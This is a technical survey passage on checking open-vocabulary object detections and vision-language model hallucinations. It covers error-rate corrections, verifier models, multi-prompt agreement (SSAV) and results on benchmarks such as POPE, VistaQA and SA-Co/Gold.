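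A missed object is worse than a false box in this setting. If the generator draws a chair that it should have left out and Grounding DINO misses it, training rewards the model for denying that a visible chair is there. After training, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at recognising objects that were present fell from 94.9% to 87.4%, while the share of false assumptions it rejected rose from 5.9% to 83.5%. Khayatan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the model becoming more cautious. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen2-VL trained on the same images and its accuracy hardly changed (93.3% before and 93.4% after).

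These accuracies come from the researchers' own benchmark, HalluScope, which uses real COCO photographs. Grounding DINO also helped label it, but under a more careful rule. An object without a box counts as absent, and one that scores above 0.6 counts as present. A vision-language model decides when there is a box with a lower score. The 0.6 threshold can't separate right from wrong boxes by itself, because their scores can be nearly equal. Grounding DINO reported a shopping bag in one photograph as a "handbag" with a score of 0.598, and a clearly visible umbrella in another scored 0.612.

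The rule treats a missing box as final evidence that an object is absent, but it sets the detector's thresholds low, at 0.35 and 0.4, so that fewer real objects go without a box. This makes a missing box stronger evidence of absence and leaves the doubtful boxes to the second model. However, if Grounding DINO never draws a box on some kind of object, both the training data and the benchmark may label that object absent even when it is in the image. A model that learned to deny that such objects are present would then score higher.

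### Detections as evidence for a judging model

In *VL-GENRM*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images, which requires examples of good and bad answers. They had a weak vision-language model write answers likely to contain errors, and a language model listed the objects each answer mentioned. They then looked for those objects with Grounding DINO and Detectron2, a library of detection software. They labelled an answer a hallucination if any object it mentioned was missing from the detectors' list.

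This treats the lack of a detection as proof that an object is absent, and the risk of a mistake increases with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer correctly names five objects, and the detectors have an independent 10% chance of missing each one. They then have a 41% chance of missing at least one, which gives the correct answer the wrong label. The damage is probably smaller than this suggests, because the weak model's answers often do contain errors.

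Answers that passed this filter went to a stronger model, which received the image and the list of detected objects and judged whether the answer was broadly correct. The model was told that the list may be incomplete, so an object missing from it could still be in the image. A model that later wrote critiques of the answers received a similar warning. An object's absence from the list was therefore grounds for rejecting an answer in the first step, but only very weak evidence against it in the later ones.

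The instructions protect less against false boxes. They describe a statement about a listed object as "likely correct" and don't mention that the detector may have listed an object that isn't in the image. The critique writer is at least told to look at the image too. If Grounding DINO had listed "tractor" for the photograph of the dog, the judging model would have had a reason to accept an answer that mentioned a tractor.

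The warning is misplaced for a detector with many false positives. At the illustrative rates, a box from the open-vocabulary detector is 3.1 times as likely when the object is present as when it is absent, while the absence of a box is 4.9 times as likely when the object is absent as when it is present. The absence of a box is therefore the stronger evidence. The warning suits a closed-vocabulary detector better, because that detector cannot report objects outside its classes.

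Checking the training examples had mixed results. On the hallucination questions in VLRewardBench, a test for models that act as judges, it raised the accuracy of a judge based on Qwen-VL from 70.1% to 78.2%, but the accuracy of one based on InternVL fell from 77.2% to 76.6%. The checked examples also included bad answers that a language model had created by replacing objects in good ones, so even the improvement with Qwen-VL doesn't isolate the effect of the detectors.

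### Measuring the error rates first

Mohammad and Younis treat a detector's report of absence as a test with known error rates. They wanted to predict which of 21 vision-language models would make the fewest mistakes on a new collection of images, without running the models on it. Questions about an absent object that the scene suggests, such as a remote control in a living room, easily mislead some models, so the best choice depends on how common these questions are.

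To estimate their share, the researchers run a detector and call an object absent when its highest score is below a threshold. Let $s$ be the share of absent objects that the detector correctly calls absent, $f$ the share of present objects that it wrongly calls absent, and $d$ the true share of absent objects. The share it calls absent is then $q = ds + (1-d)f$, which gives

$$d = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

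Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

One experiment used OWLv2 on DASH-B, a set of web images chosen because they had made vision-language models hallucinate. On a labelled half of the data, OWLv2 called 97.6% of the absent objects absent ($s$ = 0.976), along with 10.4% of the objects that were present ($f$ = 0.104). If OWLv2 calls 54% of all the objects absent, the corrected estimate of the share that are absent is (0.54 − 0.104)/(0.976 − 0.104), or 0.50. On six test sets from the other half, the corrected estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, and the true share was 0.50.

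These measured rates give likelihood ratios. The detector was 9.4 times as likely to report absence when the object was absent as when it was present, and 37 times as likely to report presence when the object was present as when it was absent. An open-vocabulary detector can therefore provide strong evidence, at least when someone has set its threshold on labelled images of the same kind.

For two other datasets, Mohammad and Younis used a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, but only for objects in COCO's classes. In a version that relied entirely on COCO labels, they made no estimate for 19 test sets because fewer than half of the questions concerned those classes. They therefore avoided treating a missing detection as evidence when the detector had no class for the object.

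In the same version, error rates transferred badly from one dataset to another. The version underestimated the share of misleading questions by between 0.08 and 0.60 on every test set that had many of them. On two OpenImages test sets where the true share was 0.80, it estimated 0.20 and 0.36. Error rates measured on labelled OpenImages images gave better estimates, between 0.67 and 0.82, on four later OpenImages test sets with the same true share. Measuring those rates required 650 labelled examples.

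The correction also works poorly when the test is weak. The researchers used CLIP to judge absence in COCO images, with an $s$ of 0.377 and an $f$ of 0.213, so the ratio of an absence report was only 1.8. Because the formula divides by the difference between $s$ and $f$, which is 0.164, an error of five percentage points in $q$ becomes an error of 30 points in the estimate. For six test sets with a true share of 0.80, the estimates ranged from 0.59 to 1.00.

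Even rough estimates can be good enough to choose a model. On new images from OpenImages and Objects365, the model chosen from such estimates got 18.8% of the questions wrong, compared with 30.4% for the model that had done best on the researchers' labelled COCO questions. On new COCO images, the two choices had similar error rates, 6.4% and 6.6%. The researchers attribute this similarity to the COCO questions, which nearly every model answered correctly, rather than to CLIP's poor estimates.

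They also used a detector to check their own edited images. To measure how easily a scene misleads each model, they had erased objects from 100 COCO photographs with software that fills in the background. A COCO-trained detector still reported the erased object in 20 of them, with a score of at least 0.3. Each of these boxes could be a false positive suggested by the rest of the scene, or a response to a shadow or outline the software left behind. When they dropped these 20 photographs, the correlation between their measure and the models' hallucination rates on unedited images rose from 0.78 to 0.89, so at least some of the boxes had probably picked up real traces of the erased objects.

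## Checking a detection before relying on it

A program can check a detection before relying on it by using a verifier, a second model or rule that accepts or rejects a box the detector has drawn. For example, when Grounding DINO labels a golden retriever "tractor", a verifier might examine the boxed part of the photograph, find no tractor and discard the box.

A verifier checks only the boxes that the detector proposes, so it can't recover a tractor that the detector missed. It will usually reduce the number of tractors found slightly by rejecting some correct boxes. Verification therefore suits a detector that finds most objects but also reports many that aren't there. It can't help a closed-vocabulary detector find tractors if the detector has no class for them.

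### The arithmetic of a second check

The open-vocabulary detector from the earlier example reports a truck in 85% of the photographs that have one and in 27% of those that don't. If a verifier passes 95% of the true detections and 20% of the false ones, the two together will report a truck in 81% of the photographs that have one (0.85 × 0.95) and in 5% of those that don't (0.27 × 0.20).

The general rule for an absent object is

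$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{absent}) = P(\text{box} \mid \text{absent}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{box}, \text{absent})$$

The last factor is easy to get wrong because it concerns only photographs in which the detector has already made a mistake. A verifier might wrongly report a truck in 5% of randomly chosen photographs without one, but in 60% of the truck-free photographs where the detector reported one, because both models mistake the same delivery van for a truck. At that 60% pass rate, false reports fall only from 27% to 16%.

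| System | Reports when present | Reports when absent | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a report is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detector alone | 85% | 27% | 3.1 | 0.44 |
| verifier passes 20% of false detections | 81% | 5% | 15 | 0.79 |
| verifier passes 60% of false detections | 81% | 16% | 5.0 | 0.55 |

The last column assumes, as before, that 20% of the photographs show a truck.

Lowering the detector's threshold can reduce the number of missed objects. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-report rate to 60%. If the verifier still passes 95% of correct detections and 20% of false ones, the combined system reports 90% of the trucks, more than the detector found alone at its old threshold, with a false-report rate of 12%. However, the verifier has many more boxes to check, and the verifier's pass rates may be worse on the doubtful boxes that the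 lower threshold adds.

*No Labels, No Problem* (2025) uses this approach to produce training labels. The researchers lower Grounding DINO's threshold so that it draws too many boxes, then filter them in three steps with GPT-5-mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI. One step checks for duplicates. A second box on the same dog is correctly labelled "dog", so a filter that only checks labels would keep it.

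### Asking a model about the box

Pelican includes a verifier of this kind. After Grounding DINO draws a box, the program gives the box's coordinates to LLaVA-1.6 and asks whether the object is there.

In the main text, Sahu and colleagues present this check as a general way to reduce Grounding DINO's false positives. But according to the appendix, they added it for only one benchmark, GAVIE, on which GPT-4o grades the accuracy of answers from 0 to 10. Pelican's results on MMHal-Bench and MME therefore don't show the check's effect.

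On 250 GAVIE questions, Pelican raised the accuracy of all five models, most for mPLUG-Owl (from 3.88 to 6.55) and least for LLaVA-1.6 (from 6.13 to 6.33). Sahu and colleagues did not test Pelican on GAVIE without the box check, so the check's contribution is unknown. LLaVA-1.6 had the least room to improve, but it was also checking objects from its own answers. If it mistakes a hay bale for a tractor and Grounding DINO draws a box on the bale, LLaVA-1.6 may well repeat the mistake when asked to confirm the box.

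Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, measured how often vision-language models repeat such mistakes. They had a model describe an image, then showed it the image again and asked about each object separately, for example "Is there a dog in this image?" The models answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. The other 38% to 56% passed this check, which is not far from the 60% in the worked example.

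A stricter threshold would not separate these remaining errors from real objects, because the models gave both similar probabilities of "yes". Wang and Lai did better by combining the answers with a small classifier that uses the model's internal features. The classifier ranked 68% to 82% of the confidently repeated errors among the riskiest 35% of all objects, but only 17% to 29% of the real objects that the model had also confirmed. The internal features therefore often contained information about the error even when the model's answer was wrong.

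Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes" whatever the image shows, a bias that Sahu and colleagues list among the causes of hallucination. LLaVA-1.6 made this mistake fairly rarely on POPE, but its error rate would probably be higher on a detector's false positives.

When a program reasons in several steps, a check at the end may come too late. To find "the dog to the left of the tractor", it looks for both objects and then compares their positions, so if it mistakes something else for the tractor, it can choose the wrong dog. *VIRO* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small verifier to each step to check that an object exists or that a spatial relation holds. If a check fails, the program can report that there is no such target. The system's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with and without the target, was 61.1%. A program that always returned a box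 could score at most 50%, because it would be wrong on every image without the target.

### Rescoring a box with CLIP

Practitioners also use CLIP to check a detector's boxes. They crop the photograph to the box, compare the crop with several candidate labels using CLIP, and keep the box only if the detector's label fits best or scores above a threshold.

The result depends heavily on the list of names. Suppose CLIP gives the crop of the golden retriever a similarity of 0.29 with "dog" and 0.18 with "tractor". The program would reject the box because "dog" has the higher similarity. If the list contained only "tractor", the program would accept the box however low the similarity was. The program could instead require a minimum similarity, but someone would have to choose that minimum using labelled crops.

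CLIP was trained on whole images with captions rather than on boxes, so some of its errors should differ from a detector's. It is a less independent check on OWL-ViT, which is built from a CLIP-style model. Cropping to the detected box also removes surroundings that may have misled the detector, but without them a small, distant tractor can be an unrecognisable blur.

CLIP was poor at recognizing that an object was absent when Mohammad and Younis used it on whole COCO images, but it may do better on crops, where the object fills most of the picture.

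### Agreement between wordings

A detector can also serve as its own check if the program asks for the same object in different words. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, assume that different wordings will lead a detector to the same place if the object is there, and often to different places if it is not. Their method, SSAV, checks objects that a vision-language model has mentioned:

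1. It gives OWL-ViT four prompts, one at a time. For a tractor, they are "tractor", "a photo of tractor", "an image containing tractor" and "tractor in the scene".
2. It takes the highest-scoring box for each prompt and averages the four scores. This average is the semantic score, $S_{\text{sem}}$.
3. It links any two of these boxes that have an IoU of at least 0.5 and finds the largest linked group.
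4. It computes the share of the prompts in that group ($\rho$), the average IoU between the group's boxes ($u$), and how clearly each box beat the runner-up for its prompt ($d$, which is 0.5 for a tie and approaches 1 for a clear win). If the group has only one box, $u$ is set to 0.25.
5. It combines the results:

$$S_{\text{spa}} = \rho \, u \, \bar{d} \qquad S = \sqrt{S_{\text{sem}} \, S_{\text{spa}}}$$

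Here $\bar{d}$ is the average of $d$ over the group. The square root of the product is low if either score is low, so a high score from scattered boxes is not enough. These are invented numbers for the photograph of the dog:

| Object and boxes | $S_{\text{sem}}$ | $\rho$ | $u$ | $\bar{d}$ | $S_{\text{spa}}$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog", all four boxes on the dog | 0.55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
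| "tractor", boxes scattered | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| "tractor", all four boxes on the dog | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The third row shows a weakness of the method. If a detector gives the only available name to the most prominent object, all four wordings will produce the same wrong box, and their agreement will make it look reliable. SSAV might therefore work much less well with Grounding DINO than with OWL-ViT.

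For a yes-or-no question, SSAV adds $\lambda(S - \tau)$ to the vision-language model's margin in favour of "yes", where $S$ is the score, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda = 3$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a score of 0.19 lowers the margin by 0.93, which reverses a "yes" only if its margin was smaller than that. In longer descriptions, SSAV deletes objects that score too low.

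Ren and colleagues tested it on POPE questions about three kinds of absent object: random ones, common ones, and ones that often appear together with something in the image. They also counted how many of 500 descriptions mentioned at least one absent object. The first three columns give accuracy without and with SSAV:

| Model | Random | Common | Often appear together | Descriptions with an absent object |
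|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 90.3% → 88.5% | 84.8% → 86.6% | 79.9% → 83.1% | 49.4% → 32.8% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 80.3% → 88.1% | 71.8% → 84.6% | 67.8% → 80.8% | 60.0% → 36.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 76.1% → 85.8% | 70.5% → 83.7% | 64.8% → 77.2% | 32.0% → 19.4% |

SSAV helps the two weaker models a lot. For LLaVA-1.5, it helps with the harder questions but lowers accuracy on the easy ones, where the model already made few mistakes and SSAV rejects some real objects.

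Much of the benefit comes from consulting a detector at all. On one set of hard questions, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 77.7% alone, 80.2% with a single OWL-ViT prompt, 80.5% with the average score of four prompts, and 82.0% with the full method. Averaging the four scores without comparing the boxes reduced the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object to 33.0%, almost the same as the full method's 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random reduced it to 43.4%, so over a third of the improvement could come from mentioning fewer objects.

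SSAV also deleted real objects. Of the 464 objects it removed from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, 373 were clearly hallucinated and 38 were ambiguous, so at least 53 deletions were mistakes. A stronger correction loses more real objects. On the hard questions, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 lowered the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5 confirmed from 84.9% to 72.1%.

SSAV can also give low scores to real objects when an image contains several of the same kind. In a photograph of a flock, the detector may box a different sheep for each of the four wordings, so the boxes don't overlap and the sheep get a low score. Ren and colleagues suggest comparing several boxes per prompt instead of one.

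Agreement between different detectors may be better evidence than agreement between wordings. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) uses three detectors to confirm objects before including them in a caption, because a single detector may have biases from its training data. It accepts a newly proposed object if the detectors' combined confidence reaches 0.5. This should remove errors that only one detector makes, but three early-fusion detectors might all make the same error, such as labeling the dog "tractor".

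### Verifiers trained on human decisions

Meta trained its own verifiers while building SAM 3. Human annotators had first checked the model's proposed outlines, and Carion and colleagues used their decisions to fine-tune Llama 3.2, a language model that can also process images. This produced two verifiers:

- The mask verifier sees one outline drawn on the image, together with the phrase, and rates whether the outline is good and matches the phrase.
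- The exhaustivity verifier sees all the accepted outlines and judges whether they cover every matching object in the image.

The exhaustivity verifier can detect that an object was missed but can't outline it. In Meta's labelling process, such images go to a person who adds the missing outlines.

The researchers also tested the verifiers as an addition to the finished SAM 3. They replaced its presence score with a score from the exhaustivity verifier. They then used the mask verifier to remove bad outlines. These are the results on SA-Co/Gold:

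| Version | MCC | F1 on positives | cgF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 0.82 | 65.9 | 54.0 |
| with the verifier's presence score | 0.86 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| with bad outlines also removed | 0.87 | 71.1 | 62.3 |
| people | 0.94 | 77.0 | 72.8 |

The verifiers close a little under half of the gap to human performance, and nearly all of the gain comes from the new presence score. That score also raised F1 by almost five points on images where the object was present, probably by restoring some correct outlines that SAM 3's own presence score had suppressed. A verifier can therefore recover an object that the detector located but scored too low, if the program lets it change the score as well as reject detections.

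Both verifiers were trained on labels from Meta's annotators, and people following the same procedure labelled the test images, so the gain may be smaller on images from elsewhere. When the researchers applied the verifiers to new kinds of images, the mask verifier worked well without further training, but the exhaustivity verifier needed some new human labels.

Checking detections with a fine-tuned language model also takes more computing than running SAM 3 alone, which needs 30 milliseconds per image on a fast processor. But in labelling, the extra computing saves human time. In a test on food and drink, these models cut the average time a person spent on a phrase with no match from 30 seconds to 6.

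### Searching a robot's memory

A robot sent to fetch scissors may have to search hundreds of stored images. If it wrongly detects scissors in one of them, it makes a useless trip. In *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026) tested how well different systems recognise that an object is absent.

They used images of eight apartments, with 100 to 1,000 images and 100 queries for each. About 30% of the queries named an object that was not in the apartment. Most of the systems work in two stages. The first picks the five most promising images, using either CLIP or captions that the language model Gemma 3 wrote in advance. The second chooses one of the five or reports that the object is absent.

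Specificity is the share of absent objects that a system correctly reports as absent. Recall is the share of present objects for which it returns a correct image:

| First stage | Second stage | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| captions | always take the best match | 0% | 66.7% |
| captions | language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| captions | SAM 3 | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| captions | language model with SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
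| CLIP | SAM 3 | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| none | SAM 3 on every image | 67.6% | 72.5% |

Without a visual check, the systems returned an image for nearly every absent object. The language model could guess from context, so a caption mentioning a kitchen sink and a bottle of cleaner could lead it to report dish soap. With SAM 3 as the verifier, false reports fell to 7.5%, but the system missed more than a third of the objects that were present. Letting the language model override SAM 3 recovered many of the missed objects but tripled the false reports.

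SAM 3 falsely reported 32% of absent objects when it searched every image and 7.5% when it checked only the five selected using captions. Searching more images gave it more chances to make a mistake, but the difference would have been much larger if errors fell on images at random. If a typical apartment had 500 images, a 32% chance of at least one false report would then mean an error rate of about 0.08% per image, and checking five images would produce a false report for only 0.4% of absent objects. The captions evidently select the images most likely to confuse SAM 3, so a verifier's error rate on random images can be very misleading.

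The wording of the query caused some of the misses. In the two-stage systems, SAM 3's recall was 17 to 19 percentage points lower for descriptions such as "backpack by the couch" than for short names. The systems in which a language model made the final choice had similar recall for both.

Checking five images with SAM 3 took about 2 seconds on the robot's older graphics card, and adding the language model raised this to 10 seconds. Searching all 450 images from a test in a university building took about 3 minutes. Gemma 3 also needed about 10 seconds per image to write the captions beforehand. In that building, the system with captions and SAM 3 found 18 of the 21 objects that were present and made one false report. This is weak evidence that the system would do better there than in the apartments, because there were so few queries.

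### Checking the question

Sometimes the false detection begins with the question. "What color is the tractor?" assumes that there is a tractor, and a model intent on answering may find one. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Ungroundable*, built a system for VistaQA, a benchmark of 1,157 questions in which 314 ask about something absent. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the question and boxes its evidence, and SAM 3 turns the boxes into outlines. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then checks the assumption without seeing the answer:

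1. It receives the image and the question, with instructions not to answer but to name anything that the question assumes and the image lacks.
2. If it names something, the program asks it whether there is any such thing in the image.
3. If it says "no", the program replaces the answer with a statement that the thing is absent and deletes the outlines.

On 150 practice questions about absent objects, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged the object as missing 68 times when it was answering the question and 138 times when its only task was to check whether the object was present.

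The VistaQA results also show how two checks combine in practice:

| Stage | Questions about something absent (314) | Sound questions (843) |
|---|---|---|
| model names something missing | 273 (87%) | 434 (51%) |
| model confirms that it is missing | 225 (72%) | 110 (13%) |

With the first prompt, the model objected far too often, including to half of the sound questions. The tendency to say "yes" therefore depends on the wording, since asking the model to look for something missing can push it the other way. With the second prompt, the same model checked its own objections and kept 82% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones. A second check can therefore be useful without a second model if the question is different enough.

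The check changed the answer to 222 of the 314 questions about something absent. It also replaced 110 answers to questions about something present, 63 of which had been right. Many of these mistakes involved very small images from a robot, for which the check wrongly replaced 34% of such answers. The false-alarm rate was 13% on VistaQA, compared with 4% on the researchers' practice questions. The check raised the system's score for answers and outlines from 45.5 to 49.0 out of 100. It helped because more than a quarter of the questions asked about something absent, and it could easily do harm where such questions are rare.

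In a later version, the researchers kept the original answer whenever SAM 3 found the supposedly missing object with a score of at least 0.4. This reduced the wrong objections from 110 to 64 but also the correct ones from 225 to 189, for a small net gain. SAM 3's false positives probably account for many of the 36 correct objections that were lost.

### Time, lost detections and higher thresholds

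The time a check adds depends mainly on the verifier's size and how often the program runs it. SSAV needed four OWL-ViT runs for each object but added only 16% to the time LLaVA-1.5 took to describe an image, because OWL-ViT is much smaller. Wang and Lai's method added 7% to 20% to the time on COCO images.

A program can save time by checking only doubtful detections. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) uses a score from the first model to find suspicious boxes and runs a second model only on those. This took an average of 1.36 to 1.41 model runs per item, compared with 2 when an open-vocabulary detector checks every item.

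The number of real objects lost depends on how strict the verifier is. When Wang and Lai set their method to reject 20% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned, the number of hallucinated objects fell from 431 to 183, but the descriptions also lost 50 of the 1,232 real ones. When they set it to reject 50%, only 19 hallucinated objects remained, but the descriptions lost 412 real ones. The stricter setting would make sense for a robot that wastes a trip on every false report, but not for a search for missing people, where overlooking someone is far worse than checking an empty spot.

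Raising the detector's threshold also removes false detections while losing some real ones, and it takes no extra time. In the earlier breakdown of the open detector's scores, boxes above 0.6 appeared in 50% of the photographs with a truck and 5% of those without. A threshold of 0.6 therefore gives the same false-report rate as the better verifier but finds 50% of the trucks instead of 81%, so the verifier is clearly worth using here.

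The case for the verifier that shares the detector's mistakes is weaker. With this verifier, the combined system gives 16% false reports and finds 81% of the trucks. Without it, a threshold between 0.35 and 0.6 could also give 16% false reports while finding about 68% of the trucks, if both rates fall evenly between those two points. If the verifier passed only 80% of the true detections instead of 95%, the combined system would also find 68%, and the higher threshold would work equally well without a verifier.

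A higher threshold is also enough when the detector's scores already separate present from absent objects. On LVIS, OV-DINO's scores did this fairly well, so a verifier could add little, but Grounding DINO's scores did not. When false boxes score higher than correct ones, as in some of Mumuni and Mumuni's medical and plant images, only a check that uses information other than the scores can help.
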